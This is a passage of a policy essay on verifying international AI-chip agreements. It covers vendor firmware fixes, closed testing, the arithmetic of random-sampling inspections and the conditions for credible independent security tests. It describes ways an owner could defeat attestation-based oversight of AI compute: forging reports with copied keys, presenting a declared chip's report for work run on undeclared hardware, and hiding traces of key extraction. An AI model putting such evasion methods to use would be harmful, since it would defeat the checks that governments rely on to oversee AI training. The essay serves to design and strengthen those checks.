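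Vendors can also fix many known flaws. NVIDIA can correct the driver bugs that GPUBreach used, for example, and an inspector could require the chip's report to show the new driver version. But vendors cannot rewrite the boot ROM or the memory encryption of chips they have already sold, and a treaty would have to cover those chips for as long as they remained useful.

A fix may also come too late for a particular chip, because updating the firmware does not make a key secret again if an old flaw has already exposed it. Intel's partial remedy is a factory reset, which gives a server CPU a new platform identity, and certificates of ownership for the old identity stop working. But the owner performs the reset, and an owner who stole the first key through the memory bus could probably steal the second the same way.

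### Closed chips and private tests

Secrecy does not imply that a chip is weak, and the closed parts may be better than the open ones. NVIDIA employs its own security engineers, certification laboratories see documents that the public does not, and a government could demand access as a condition of using the chips for verification.

An agreement between rivals needs evidence that both sides can check. A private test by NVIDIA or a classified test by the US government would not persuade China. Similarly, private or classified Chinese tests of Huawei's chips would not persuade the United States, and university researchers have published no attacks on those chips.

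Partial openness may not be enough either. Google publishes the firmware files for its confidential virtual machines and signs their measurements, so a customer can check that a machine runs the file Google intended. But Google does not publish the source code, and outsiders cannot rebuild the file and would have to decode it to find out what it does. An inspector who received NVIDIA's firmware in the same form could confirm that every chip ran the same program without knowing whether it recorded every training run.

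This premise holds for the published evidence, but it could become false because it depends on what the vendor and governments agree to disclose. The other limits are in hardware.

### Catching cheats by sampling

Detection may not have to be certain to deter cheating. A state that expects to be caught will often decide not to cheat, and random inspections can make getting caught likely even if inspectors see only a tiny share of the chips.

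Suppose a country has declared a million AI chips and altered 1% of them, or 10,000. A chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being unaltered. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

so inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The total number of chips hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 300. The altered share matters a great deal. If the owner has altered only 0.1%, inspectors need about 3,000 chips for the same result.

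Inspectors have to choose at random what to check and give the owner no time to prepare. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for listing only "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date can move the suspicious chips out of the building first.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they examine one. If they do so with probability d, the chance of catching at least one is

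1 − (1 − 0.01 × d)^300.

| Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% |

An examination that misses some altered chips is still useful, because inspectors can compensate by examining more chips. If it catches only half of the altered chips examined, examining 600 chips instead of 300 brings the chance of detection back to 95%. Inspectors also have to avoid false alarms. If the examination wrongly flags 1% of unaltered chips, inspecting 300 chips in a country that has altered none has a 95% chance of producing at least one false accusation.

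The attacks on attestation matter for the bottom row. Suppose inspectors request signed reports from 300 chips instead of visiting them. If the owner has copied the keys out of the altered chips, an ordinary computer can sign a valid report for each one. The inspectors then cannot recognise an altered chip, even if they request reports from all million chips.

The owner can get the same result without a stolen GPU key by borrowing a report from another chip. The owner declares a genuine chip that runs only permitted work, and runs the forbidden training on an undeclared one. When inspectors ask about the work, the owner gives them a report from the declared chip, and everything in it is true. Inspectors cannot find the undeclared chip by sampling from the list of declared chips, so they would need some other way to know that the list was complete, such as sales records or the building's electricity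 use.

Inspectors can make it harder to cheat with copied keys by keeping a register of keys and checking for duplicates. Each key belongs to one chip, so one stolen key could not then stand in for 10,000 chips. The owner would have to extract 10,000 keys or keep 10,000 chips off the register. Extracting that many keys is a serious obstacle if each one takes a day in a laboratory, but a small one if a program can do it.

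Inspections that can miss a violation by chance, such as by picking the wrong chips, can be repeated until they are likely to find it. If each year's inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding a violation, the chance of finding it within four years is about 94%. But repetition does not make up for a flaw that the owner can exploit every time, because a forged report that passes in the first year will probably pass in the next three.

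Physical inspection restores much of the sampling argument. Inspectors could choose a chip, remove it themselves and check it in their own laboratory for altered wiring, blown fuses or a damaged package. But they would miss key extraction that left no physical trace. For example, an owner who had used the TEE.fail equipment could remove it before the inspectors arrived. On-chip verification therefore depends more on whether someone can extract a key undetected than on how many chips inspectors sample.

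### What a credible test would need

Nobody can answer that question about current NVIDIA chips from public evidence. Independent researchers could answer it with a programme of tests, but not under the conditions in which university groups now work.

The testers would need documentation, which for an NVIDIA GPU includes the full start-up sequence, which processor holds each key, what the fuses mean and what the registers that stay visible in confidential mode do. They would also need the firmware's source code and a way to rebuild the exact file that the chip runs. NVIDIA has legitimate secrets, so the parties would have to agree on terms. For example, testers might read the code only at a supervised site and publish their security findings but not the code. The parties should settle these terms before anyone finds a flaw, because afterwards the vendor would have a strong reason to protect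 itself.

Testers would need sample chips, and enough of them to destroy some. Chips of the same model can differ a lot, as the Rowhammer tests on the A6000 showed. If an attack works on one chip in ten, testers have to try 29 chips to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. They should pick the chips from ordinary stock, because a vendor could choose unusually good ones. For the newest chips, they would also need equipment for testing HBM3 memory outside the GPU.

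Freedom to publish matters just as much. A vendor should have a fixed period to prepare fixes, which it cannot extend alone. NVIDIA's current disclosure programme would not meet this condition. The testers should also publish their failures, including the methods, time and number of chips used, because failing to extract a key after two years with a hundred chips is much stronger evidence of security than failing after a week with one.

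Most of all, the threat model has to include the owner. The testers should be free to open the package, disturb the voltage and clock, replace parts, control the host's software and network, and keep trying for months. They should have to hide what they did as well, because an attack that leaves obvious damage may be acceptable if inspectors visit. The vendor and the governments could agree on the goals in advance:

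- Extract an identity or attestation key, with and without leaving a trace.
- Get an inspector to accept a report for work that ran on a different chip.
- Erase or alter a record of past use.
- Keep a chip running after its licence has expired.

Teams from each side of a proposed agreement should carry out the tests, since neither government is likely to trust the other's results. The teams would have to repeat the tests for each new generation of chips and each major firmware change. Governments would probably have to pay, because university grants have so far bought access to only a few cards.
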